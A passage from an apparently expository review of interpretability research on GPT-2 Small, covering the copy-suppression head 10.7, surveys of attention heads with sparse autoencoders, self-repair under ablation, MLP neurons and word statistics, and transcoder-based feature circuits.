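The 76.9% looks less impressive next to other heads' scores. Head 10.7 scored higher than any other head in the last three layers, but the restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many of those heads. The restrictions are also fairly lenient, since 5% of the earlier tokens is still about fifty tokens near the end of a 1,024-token text.

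The ablation also leaves the head's attention weights as they are in the full model, so it tests what the head does once it attends to a word. It doesn't test what determines when the head acts and how strongly, which McDougall and colleagues say they haven't explained. When they recomputed the head's attention using only the predicted tokens in the residual stream, and left its output alone, the score fell to 25% (last two rows of the table). It rose to 61% when they included related words and fitted two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 in all. Even with that much fitting, a good part of the head's timing remains unexplained.

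This last test failed on 57 of 6,000 completions, which had a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of the 57, the head attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues think that in most of the failures the head was suppressing a name that their test missed, so the failures don't suggest that the head has a separate function.

### Changing predictions and improving them

The table's measures differ because KL divergence counts every change to the predictions, whether or not it improves them, while loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the true next token has a probability of 0.1%, and ablating the head doubles it to 0.2%. The loss falls by 0.69 nats, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003, because nearly all the probability stays on the same tokens. An explanation that misses many such cases can do well on KL divergence and badly on loss.

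The two loss scores also differ because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average change in loss but not in the average size of the change. In an invented example, removing a head raises the loss by 0.30 on one token and lowers it by 0.20 on another. Keeping only the explained part of the head changes these figures to 0.15 and 0.14. The average rise in loss falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so the explanation scores 90%. But the average size of the change falls only from 0.25 to 0.145, which gives a score of 42%. For head 10.7, the scores are 82% and 45%, so copy suppression accounts for most of the head's average benefit to the model but less than half of its token-by-token effect on the loss.

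Such cancellation is common because head 10.7 raises the loss almost as often as it lowers it. On a random sample of OpenWebText, most heads in layers 9 to 11 also had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions.

The head's net benefit is also small. McDougall and colleagues plotted the model's loss with different routes out of the head removed, on a scale that runs from 3.030 to 3.044 nats. Removing the head therefore raises the loss by about 0.01 nats, and at most by about 0.014. An increase of 0.014 nats would lower the typical probability of the true next token from 4.83% to 4.76%. If copy suppression accounts for 82% of that increase, it reduces the loss by about 0.011 nats. GPT-2 Small's loss is about 7.8 nats lower than uniform random guessing would give, so the best-explained head in the model contributes about 0.15% of that improvement through copy suppression.

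A footnote in the same paper gives the head's direct effect as more than 0.05 nats, which doesn't match the chart. Even 0.05 nats would be only 0.6% of the model's improvement over guessing.

McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces a head like 10.7. One of their theories resembles the suggestion that negative name movers hedge the model's predictions. Removing the head's direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head does restrain it. But this may be a side effect of a head that formed for another reason, such as correcting earlier heads that copy too much.

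### A survey of all 144 heads

No one has studied the other heads on ordinary text in this much detail, but Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked at all of them in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's attention output to get a list of the features that the layer writes, then worked out which heads each feature comes from.

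Each of a layer's 12 heads produces a vector of 64 numbers, and the autoencoder reads all 12 joined together. A feature is a direction in this space of 768 numbers, so it divides into 12 slices, one for each head. If d_{i,k} is the slice of feature i that belongs to head k, the head's share of the feature is

h_{i,k} = ‖d_{i,k}‖ / Σ_j ‖d_{i,j}‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For every head, they picked the ten features with the highest shares. Robert Krzyzanowski then inspected them by hand, looking at the texts on which each feature was most active.

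| Layers | What the features typically respond to |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens, two-token phrases, particular verbs and fragments of names |
| 4–9 | Families of related verbs, kinds of assertion and descriptions of people or things; in the later of these layers, phrases about reasoning, time and distance |
| 10–11 | Tense, timing and counterfactual statements; in the last layer, mostly grammar and the ends of common phrases |

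The survey found types of head that researchers already knew from narrower tasks, including induction, previous-token, duplicate-token and successor heads. It also found new types, such as heads that move prepositions.

All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so Kissane and colleagues infer that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small do at least two different things. They checked one of these heads, 10.2, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and helps continue web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". On artificial prompts for each task, ablating 10.2 raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer, so the head does have two unrelated uses.

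The 90% is a rough estimate because ten features are a small sample. Some heads may have only one role even if their ten features seem unrelated, and ten related features don't rule out another role. The count also depends on how broadly one defines a role. Copy suppression counts as a single role for head 10.7 even though it covers nearly every word in the vocabulary, and a reader who saw only ten of those words might not notice what they had in common.

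### From a label to an explanation

The survey's labels describe what a head writes and in which texts, but not why it attends where it does, a limitation Kissane and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the ten features because the head was mainly responsible for them, and other features may matter more to the model's predictions. The labels are also qualitative, so we can't tell from them how much of a head's effect a phrase such as "time and distance relationships" captures, whereas the figure for copy suppression is 76.9%.

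Researchers can still use a label to form a hypothesis and then test it in other ways. Layer 5 has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, which look redundant. The top features for 5.1 responded when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, so Kissane and colleagues suspected that this head needs a longer match. On repeated random tokens, its attention to the token after the earlier match rose from less than 0.3 for one-token matches to over 0.7 for longer ones. Head 5.5 already gave that token about 0.7 of its attention after a one-token match.

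Heads 5.1 and 5.5 also differ on real text. Kissane and colleagues took passages in which more than one token in a row matched earlier text, and replaced one token so that only the last still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43. This explains when each head acts, which is not known for most of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads.

In another test, the features led Kissane and colleagues to revise the explanation of the name circuit. The S-inhibition heads receive a signal about the position of the first "John", and earlier evidence suggested that this signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the name. But the three layer 5 features that mattered most on the task responded to repeated names that had earlier appeared just before or after "and". They therefore proposed that the signal encodes which side of "and"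 the name was on.

They tested this by replacing the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with output from a different prompt. In one version, that prompt had other names and filler text that changed all the distances, but the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation. In the other version, they changed only "and" to "alongside", and 43% remained. The result applies to one narrow task, but it shows that an account can pass several tests of where a signal comes from and still be wrong about what information the signal carries.

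### How later components compensate

Measurements like these depend on ablation, and ablation has a complication that first appeared in the name circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, other heads made up for most of the loss. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression accounts for part of this self-repair. For each later component, they compared its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation (x) with its contribution afterwards (y). Component c's share of the repair is then

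(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, together account for 39%. In the intact model, the name movers predict the right answer, "Mary", which causes the negative heads to attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress and stop lowering that logit. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to these heads with values from prompts about unrelated names, the negative heads no longer favoured "Mary" over "John".

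The backup name movers copy the names they attend to, but the name movers' output normally reduces their attention to "Mary". When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and raise its logit. Removing the direction that represents "Mary" from the name movers' output barely changed most backup heads' behaviour, so they must respond to something else in that output, though it isn't clear what.

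Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout in training. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so copy suppression, at least, doesn't depend on it.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect outside the name task, using text from The Pile and models that included GPT-2 Small, several Pythia models and Llama-7B. A head's direct effect is the amount it adds to the logit of the true next token through its own output. If no later component reacted to the head's removal, the logit would fall by exactly that amount. Self-repair is the difference:

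self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In one example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the model compensates for the other 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" resample-ablated single heads and looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Self-repair was common in the later layers of every model tested, but it was usually incomplete. Later components might compensate fully for the loss of a head on one token and hardly at all for the loss of the same head on another. Sometimes they overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

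Some of the repair comes from layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. It divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that predicts the right token usually writes in much the same direction as the other components that predict it, so removing the head shortens the stream and lowers S to a new value, S′. The rescaling then enlarges everything that remains:

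change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 to that logit, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's effect, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%. They sometimes describe this as a share of the self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect, and they advise against treating it as precise. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

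Another cause of self-repair is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In copy suppression, a later attention head does the subtracting instead of a neuron. In the MLP layers, a few neurons often did much of the repair on a given token, but those neurons varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

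Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, that the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer corrects the errors that remain in it. If one head doesn't correct an error, a later head does. In support, they report that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text even when nothing has been ablated. However, they point out that heads such as the S-inhibition heads form chains that other layers can't easily replace.

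### What ablation misses

Self-repair makes ablation understate what a head does, but how misleading this is depends on the cause. When a backup head takes over, the ablated model gets its answer by a route it wasn't using before, so the small drop in performance understates the removed head's contribution to the intact model. With anti-erasure, a later component was already cancelling most of the head's output, so the small drop fairly measures the head's net contribution. A single ablation score can't distinguish the two cases.

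This affects the figures for head 10.7 less than one might expect. The 76.9% measures only the head's direct effect, which McDougall and colleagues ablated without changing the input to head 11.10. Removing 10.7 triggers some compensation when that input can change, because 11.10 also suppresses copies and does so more when 10.7 is absent.

Rushing and Nanda think the problem is usually manageable when finding circuits, because researchers only need to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit. A few components tend to matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even if ablation understates their importance. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda suggest limiting the distortion by avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or patching single paths instead of whole components.

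Rushing and Nanda also note informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. Wang's 2026 experiments suggest that this isn't true of every such head in GPT-2 Small, since freezing previous-token head 4.11 did little harm to copying unless he also froze 24 other heads from its group. Rushing and Nanda measured compensation only for what a head writes directly to the logits. Head 4.11 works mainly by passing information to later heads, so their method would miss most of its role and most of what replaces it.

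## What MLP neurons and word statistics account for

The MLP layers hold two thirds of GPT-2 Small's weights outside the embeddings, yet most of the model's named circuits consist of attention heads. Late MLP layers compare the years in the year circuit, but the tests of the name circuit left all twelve MLP layers intact. Researchers have mostly studied MLP neurons in other ways, such as looking for patterns in their weights or comparing the model's predictions with counts of word sequences. Much of this work used retrained copies of GPT-2 Small or other models, so its results may not hold for the model that OpenAI released.

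### The first layer as an extended embedding

Without the first MLP layer, the model prefers the wrong name on the name task, and later layers seem to identify words mainly from that layer's output. Researchers therefore describe it as an extended embedding, which replaces the vector the model looked up for a token with a more useful one.

GPT-2's design suggests why it needs one. The model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score predictions. If e_a is the embedding of token a, then the direct path from input to output, leaving out layer normalisation, gives token b the score

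score(a → b) = e_a · e_b

This score is the same whichever token comes first. But "Obama" follows "Barack" much more often than "Barack" follows "Obama", so some component has to convert information about the current token into a prediction of the next one.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the weights that do this. A bigram prediction is the probability of the next token given only the current one. They froze each model's weights, gave every weight outside the embeddings and layer normalisation a mask value between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to minimise

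cross-entropy(bigram prediction, masked model) + λ · (average mask value)

The second term pushes masks towards zero, which removes weights. In GPT-2 Small, the best subnetwork's surprisal (its loss on each token) had a correlation of 0.979 with bigram surprisal, compared with 0.624 for the full model. In every model Chang and Bergen tried, the correlation levelled off at about 10 million weights, which is 12% of GPT-2 Small's attention and MLP weights. They show that the first MLP layer of Pythia 1B held more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer, and report similar results for the other models. GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix can't be the only cause of this, because Pythia models use a separate matrix for each.

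Training a mask can partly create the behaviour the mask is meant to find. Chang and Bergen found good bigram subnetworks even in randomly initialised models, particularly after inserting trained embeddings, and in Pythia 1B these too were concentrated in the first MLP layer. Removing the subnetwork from a trained model badly damages its predictions, which is better evidence that the model relies on these weights, though they may do more than predict bigrams.

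The first MLP layer also receives information from other tokens, through the twelve heads that run before it. One attempt to reverse-engineer GPT-2 Small by hand, using only its weights, sorted these heads by which tokens their queries and keys match:

- Heads 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 look for the rest of an unfinished word or name.
- Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 0.10 look for earlier copies of the current token. Two of these are duplicate-token heads in the name circuit.
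- Heads 0.0, 0.2, 0.8 and perhaps 0.11 look for words that reveal the topic.
- Head 0.9 seems to look for words related to the current one, but not too closely.

The same analysis found that position and token identity occupy mostly separate parts of the residual stream, with about 55 of its 768 coordinates devoted to position. It stopped before the MLP layer and assigned roles to the heads by inspecting examples, without ablating any heads.

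The first layer computes more than an extended embedding, because some of its neurons also use information about the surrounding text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the output of several first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small as a summary of that text, and identifies neurons that use this summary. One of them distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English.

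### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron has a useful role, a model trained from a different random start might develop a similar neuron. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on five retrained copies of GPT-2 Small, not on OpenAI's weights. They ran the copies on 100 million tokens from The Pile and, for each neuron in one copy, found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most. They subtracted the highest correlation with any random mixture of neurons from this correlation, then averaged the differences over the other copies. They counted a neuron as universal if this average was above 0.5.

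By this measure, 4.16% of the neurons were universal, or about 1,500 of 36,864, compared with 1.23% in GPT-2 Medium. Gurnee and colleagues say the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the share depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, using five retrained GPT-2 Smalls and 5 million tokens. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6.

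None of these percentages is a share of neurons explained. A neuron that appears in only one copy may still have a clear role, and researchers still have to work out what a universal neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues usually could. They wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which labels every token as having or lacking some property, such as containing a digit. They scored a test by how much of the variation in a neuron's activity the label accounts for:

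share of variance explained = 1 − [(1 − β) · σ₀² + β · σ₁²] / σ²

Here β is the share of tokens with the property, σ² is the variance of the neuron's activity over all tokens, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the variances among tokens without and with the property. Gurnee and colleagues describe the resulting families mainly from a retrained GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers:

| Family | What the neurons do | Where they are most common |
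|---|---|---|
| Unigram | Respond to one word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Position | Respond to certain positions in the text | First three layers |
| Previous-token | Respond to the token before the current one, such as a comma | Layers 4–6 |
| Syntax | Respond to negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | Respond to a topic, such as medicine or places in Canada | Not stated |
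| Prediction | Raise the logits of a set of tokens, such as years from 1700 to 2050 | Second half |
| Suppression | Lower the logits of a set, such as tokens with an opening bracket | Final layers |

The unigram neurons fit the idea of an extended embedding. A common word often has four tokens, since it can appear with or without a capital letter and with or without a preceding space, and some unigram neurons respond to only some of these forms. Near-duplicate neurons are common, so ablating one may have little effect.

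Suppression neurons are active more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think many neurons with independent errors may jointly estimate, for example, how likely the next token is to be a year, with some neurons raising the estimate and others lowering it.

A few neurons adjust the model's confidence without favouring any token. They add a large vector to the residual stream in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. This increases the residual stream's norm, so layer normalisation shrinks all the logits and the model becomes less certain. Gurnee and colleagues found a pair of such neurons with opposite effects on confidence in a retrained GPT-2 Small as well as in GPT-2 Medium. Their experiments fixed the neurons' activations, which shows what the neurons can do but not that the model uses them to manage uncertainty.

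Nandan and colleagues found that setting universal neurons to zero raised the loss substantially, most of all in the first layer. They also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, changed the predictions very little. That is hard to believe as worded, because knocking out eleven of the twelve MLP layers in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small made the model prefer the wrong name.

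Some well-known examples come from larger models. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* describes a neuron closely associated with the word "an", but it is in MLP 31, and GPT-2 Small has only twelve layers. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write explanations of neurons and, according to Gurnee and colleagues, found that fewer neurons had good explanations in larger models. Neurons in small models may therefore be easier to explain, although most of GPT-2 Small's neurons still belong to no named family.

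### Why most neurons resist a label

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons. For example, a network with four neurons could give each of six topics its own pair. A text about chess might activate neurons A and B, and one about sailing might activate A and C. Each neuron then responds to three unrelated topics, so no single label fits it, even though each pair corresponds to one topic.

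This arrangement works only if few features are active at once. If the text concerns two topics whose pairs are AB and CD, all four neurons are active, and later layers can't distinguish this from two topics whose pairs are AC and BD. Language suits superposition because most topics are absent from most texts. An explanation therefore has to describe combinations of neurons, which far outnumber the neurons themselves.

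The residual stream is similarly crowded. All 36,864 neurons read from it and write to it, but only 768 directions can be at right angles to each other, so most neurons overlap slightly with many others. The cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, where 0 means no overlap and 1 or −1 means the directions lie along the same line.

Wang compared these chance overlaps with the ones in GPT-2 Small. For every pair of neurons in different layers, he took the cosine between the earlier neuron's output direction and the later neuron's input direction. Of about 620 million pairs, 140,927 had a cosine of at least 0.2 in size, positive or negative, while about 14 would be expected by chance. The pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 also tended to be active together on real text, with a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

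Training has clearly connected many neurons directly, and circuits made only of heads omit these connections. But the 140,927 pairs are 0.02% of the total, and most other pairs overlap about as much as chance predicts. The count also shows only where information could pass. One neuron's signal may not affect a later neuron because other neurons cancel it, and two neurons may be active together because both respond to the same word.

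### What counts of word sequences reproduce

Instead of looking inside the model, researchers can ask how well simple rules imitate its output. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules from counts in the training data. Each rule looks at up to seven preceding tokens and keeps, drops or replaces each one with a wildcard. If α is the resulting pattern, the rule gives token t the probability

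R_α(t) = (times α is followed by t) / (times α is followed by any token)

After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows that exact phrase, and another counts what follows "the", any word, and "dog". For every prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities came closest to the model's, then checked whether rule and model ranked the same token first. He did not test GPT-2 Small. His models were a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter one trained on Wikipedia:

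| Rules, using up to seven tokens | TinyStories: same top token | Wikipedia: same top token |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: longest preceding sequence found in the training data | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that uses an unbroken run of recent tokens | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Best rule that may also use wildcards | 78.0% | 65.0% |

A Wikipedia model with 160 million parameters, nearer in size to GPT-2 Small, reached 63.8% with the full set of rules. Using a different measure of closeness raises the best scores in the table to 79% and 68%.

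The agreement in the lower rows is inflated because Nguyen chose the best rule after seeing what the model predicted. With one rule for every possible token, this method would always find a match but explain nothing. The first row uses a fixed rule, chosen without seeing the model's prediction, and it matches the model about half the time. Predictions with the same top token can also differ in the probabilities they assign. Even for the best rule, 27% of the probability would have to move to other tokens to match the TinyStories model, and 39% to match the Wikipedia model.

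*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) reports a much higher figure. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the log-probability that models give to words in real sentences: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how similar its meaning is to theirs. The 98% is the maximum over 1,418 snapshots of models at different stages of training, including retrained copies of GPT-2 Small, not the result for a finished GPT-2 Small.

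The test sentences also excluded much of the behaviour that circuits produce. Michaelov and colleagues used single sentences with no capitalised word after the first, which rules out most names and any copying from earlier paragraphs. They predicted only the probability of the word that occurred, not how the model divided the remaining probability among its other 50,000 or so tokens.

During training, a model's predictions first resemble those based on single-word frequencies, then word pairs, then longer sequences, while moving away from the shorter ones. Larger models move further from these statistics. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.57 between Pythia-70M's predictions and those of a five-word model built from Wikipedia, and 0.44 for Pythia-2.8B. Both correlations are lower partly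 because the word counts come from a different collection of text than Pythia's training data.

Word statistics can match a model's predictions without showing how the model computes them. Training rewards a model for reproducing the statistics of its text, so any good model's predictions will match those statistics, however it works inside. GPT-2 Small might predict "tea" after "a cup of" because certain neurons respond to that phrase, because an induction head copies "tea" from an earlier "a cup of tea", or because separate components raise the probability of drinks and of common nouns. All three mechanisms could give the same probability. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something inside the model, as Chang and Bergen did for pairs of words. Nguyen calls his rules a description of the predictions and not an explanation, since there is no way to know in advance which rule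 will fit.

### Stored facts

Word counts and stored facts overlap, because a phrase such as "Paris, the capital of France" is both a common sequence of words and a fact. A common hypothesis is that MLP neurons work as a key-value store. In this view, a neuron's input weights are the key, which matches a pattern such as "the capital of France", and its output weights are the value, which raises the logit for "Paris".

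Much of the research on where models store facts has used models larger than GPT-2 Small, and it has not settled the question. In GPT-2 XL, for example, patching results depend on the metric used. Chang and Bergen note that other researchers have also found links between subjects and their attributes in attention weights, so MLP layers may not be the only place facts are stored. The circuits for capitals in GPT-2 Small don't show where the facts are stored either.

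Some of the knowledge is already in the token embeddings. The hand analysis of layer 0 combined the embeddings of the main nouns in a question about who leads Germany's government and found the nearest tokens. "Merkel" ranked 32nd, behind only synonyms of those nouns and similar words. The next person was Hitler, in 50th place. The embeddings evidently associate German leaders with these nouns, but later layers would still have to select the right leader.

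### One ordinary sentence

An invented sentence gives some idea of how much of everyday text the documented circuits touch:

"The bus was late again this morning, so Sarah walked to the office and made herself a cup of tea."

This is an illustration, not a measurement. It matches words to circuits by their published descriptions, without running the model. Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, the sentence has 22, and GPT-2 Small would predict 21 of them from earlier ones. No token occurs twice, since "The" and "the" are different tokens, so the induction heads have nothing to copy. Three predictions come close to behaviours that researchers have traced:

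- "was" has to agree with "bus", as in the circuits for subject–verb agreement.
- "herself" has to agree with "Sarah", which is similar to the preliminary pronoun circuit.
- After "walked to the", the model might predict "bus" again, in which case head 10.7 would lower its logit in favour of words such as "office".

Even here the circuits cover only part of the prediction. The agreement circuits cover the choice of "was" over "were", but not why a verb comes next or why that verb isn't "stopped". The other 18 predictions include "late", "so", "walked" and "cup", which none of the named circuits explains. Several are easy to guess from the words just before them, such as "morning" after "this" and "of" after "cup". A table of word counts would get many of these right, but it wouldn't show which of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons produce them.

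## Replacing the whole model with interpretable parts

Most predictions in an ordinary sentence don't belong to any named circuit, and tracing circuits one at a time may never cover them all. Some researchers instead replace the model's components with parts that are easier to interpret, run the altered model on ordinary text and measure how much worse it predicts. Of all the methods tried on GPT-2 Small, this comes closest to giving a single figure for all text. But people would also have to understand the new parts for that figure to measure how much of the model they can explain, and researchers usually test whether the parts are understandable separately from how well the altered model predicts.

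### Rewriting activations as sums of features

Because of superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated topics. A sparse autoencoder looks instead for directions in activation space that each stand for one recognisable property. It reads an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

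‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i z_i

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than x has dimensions could copy x perfectly by using most of its features at once, without explaining anything. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of the intended result. At "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me", the only active features might be ones for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

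The penalty also tends to make the active features weaker than an accurate reconstruction requires, because shrinking an activation lowers the penalty. Some autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k most active features, with k fixed in advance.

An autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ never exactly matches the original activation x, so when researchers replace x with x̂, later layers no longer receive the error, x − x̂. A small error in a direction that many later heads use can change the prediction more than a large error in a direction that hardly any component uses. Researchers therefore have to run the model with x̂ and measure the loss to find out how much the error matters.

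Inserting even one autoencoder can make a model much worse at predicting text. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained an autoencoder on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 Small, and let it use 32 features per token. When its reconstruction replaced the residual stream at a single layer, the model predicted about as well as it had after 10% of its training. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI got the same figure, measured in training compute, when it put an autoencoder with 16 million features into one layer of GPT-4. These percentages somewhat exaggerate how much worse the models became, because loss falls fastest at the start of training, so a small increase from its final value can be equivalent to undoing most of the training.

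A feature can also be necessary for a prediction without being enough to produce it. After "Copyright (C", GPT-2 Small gives a closing bracket a probability of 82.3%. The forum post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* uses autoencoders at every layer of the residual stream to trace this prediction to a chain of features for text inside brackets. On a different prompt, about the programming language Lisp, removing these features lowered the probability of a closing bracket from 42.2% to about zero. Removing an arbitrary feature from each of the same layers lowered it by only 3 percentage points.

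A second chain, for words beginning with C, was less convincing. After "a new report from C", removing the chain eliminated the model's top prediction, but removing arbitrary features eliminated nearly all of it too. Removing every feature outside the chains ruined the output. On random web text, removing the chains changed the predictions slightly and in no clear pattern. The features the author had labelled were therefore only part of what GPT-2 Small used, even on a prompt of three tokens.

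### Imitating an MLP layer

A sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP layer's output describes that output but not how the layer computed it. A feature usually depends on many neurons, so tracing it back through the layer means accounting for all of them.

A transcoder avoids this by imitating the layer. It uses the same two equations as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP layer's input and has to predict the layer's output. If TC(x) is the transcoder's output, training minimises

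‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ · Σ_i z_i

The result is a wider MLP layer in which few units are active at once. In GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues used 24,576 features to imitate a layer of 3,072 neurons.

Researchers can then calculate how features in different layers affect each other. Suppose feature i is in an earlier layer and feature j in a later one. If d_i is the direction in which i writes and e_j is the direction that j reads, then i's direct contribution to j on a given token is

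z_i · (d_i · e_j)

Only z_i, the activation of the earlier feature, depends on the text. The product in brackets comes from the weights and is the same for every input, so it can reveal connections between features that a few test prompts can't. For example, if a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt, the weights show whether a feature for English surnames would also activate it. The formula leaves out the later feature's activation threshold and treats layer normalisation as multiplication by a constant.

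The same idea gives a quick guess at what a feature responds to. Multiplying every token's embedding by e_j ranks the vocabulary by how strongly each token would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues used this method to infer what some features do without looking at the texts that activate them. One feature in the ninth layer received input from earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, so they guessed that it responds to semicolons between academic references. The texts that most strongly activated it confirmed this, with examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This is better evidence than a label chosen after reading the examples, because the texts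 could have contradicted the guess.

Dunefsky and colleagues measured the accuracy of transcoders by replacing one MLP layer at a time with a transcoder and computing the loss on 3.2 million tokens of OpenWebText. In GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders with a similar number of active features. They plot the GPT-2 Small losses on a chart. In the text, they report the losses for one pair in Pythia-410M, which were 3.35 nats for a transcoder with 44 active features per token and 3.36 for an autoencoder with 48. The comparison is slightly biased towards transcoders, because they chose the learning rate that worked best for transcoders and used it for both.

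They also judged 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features in Pythia-410M by hand, without knowing which method each came from. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. This shows that most features have a recognisable theme, but a theme may be too vague to predict exactly when a feature is active.

### The year circuit in features

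Dunefsky and colleagues returned to the task of completing "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had found that MLP 10 was important for this task and that no single neuron in it compares two numbers. The most relevant features in the transcoder for MLP 10 got their information about the start year through head 9.1, which is also in the hand-traced circuit.

The features are easier to describe than the neurons. Each of the three features that varied most across start years responds to a particular range of years and raises the logits of the years after that range. For example, a hypothetical feature active for start years in the 30s might raise the logits of endings from 40 upwards. A handful of these features with overlapping ranges would approximate greater-than much like a lookup table, without comparing any numbers.

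To test how few features are enough, they ranked features and neurons by how much their activity varied across the 100 possible start years, kept only the top ones, and set the rest of the layer to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features outperformed the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature caused performance to drop sharply. That feature raised the logits of all years about equally, so it did not help separate valid years from invalid ones. Removing it improved performance again, but the features never matched the original model.

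The transcoder gives a simpler account of what MLP 10 does on this task, but may not show how MLP 10 does it, because the transcoder is trained to produce the same output and can do so with a different computation from the original neurons. Leaving out a feature because it lowers the score also makes the account look better than the full transcoder. The test covers one layer and one sentence template, and the model's other MLP layers are left in place.

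### Features shared between layers

Separate transcoders for every layer often contain several versions of the same feature, because information persists in the residual stream. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, reduce this duplication by letting a feature write to its own layer and all later ones. If z_k is the vector of feature activations at layer k, the imitation of layer ℓ's MLP output is

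m̂_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} · z_k + b_ℓ

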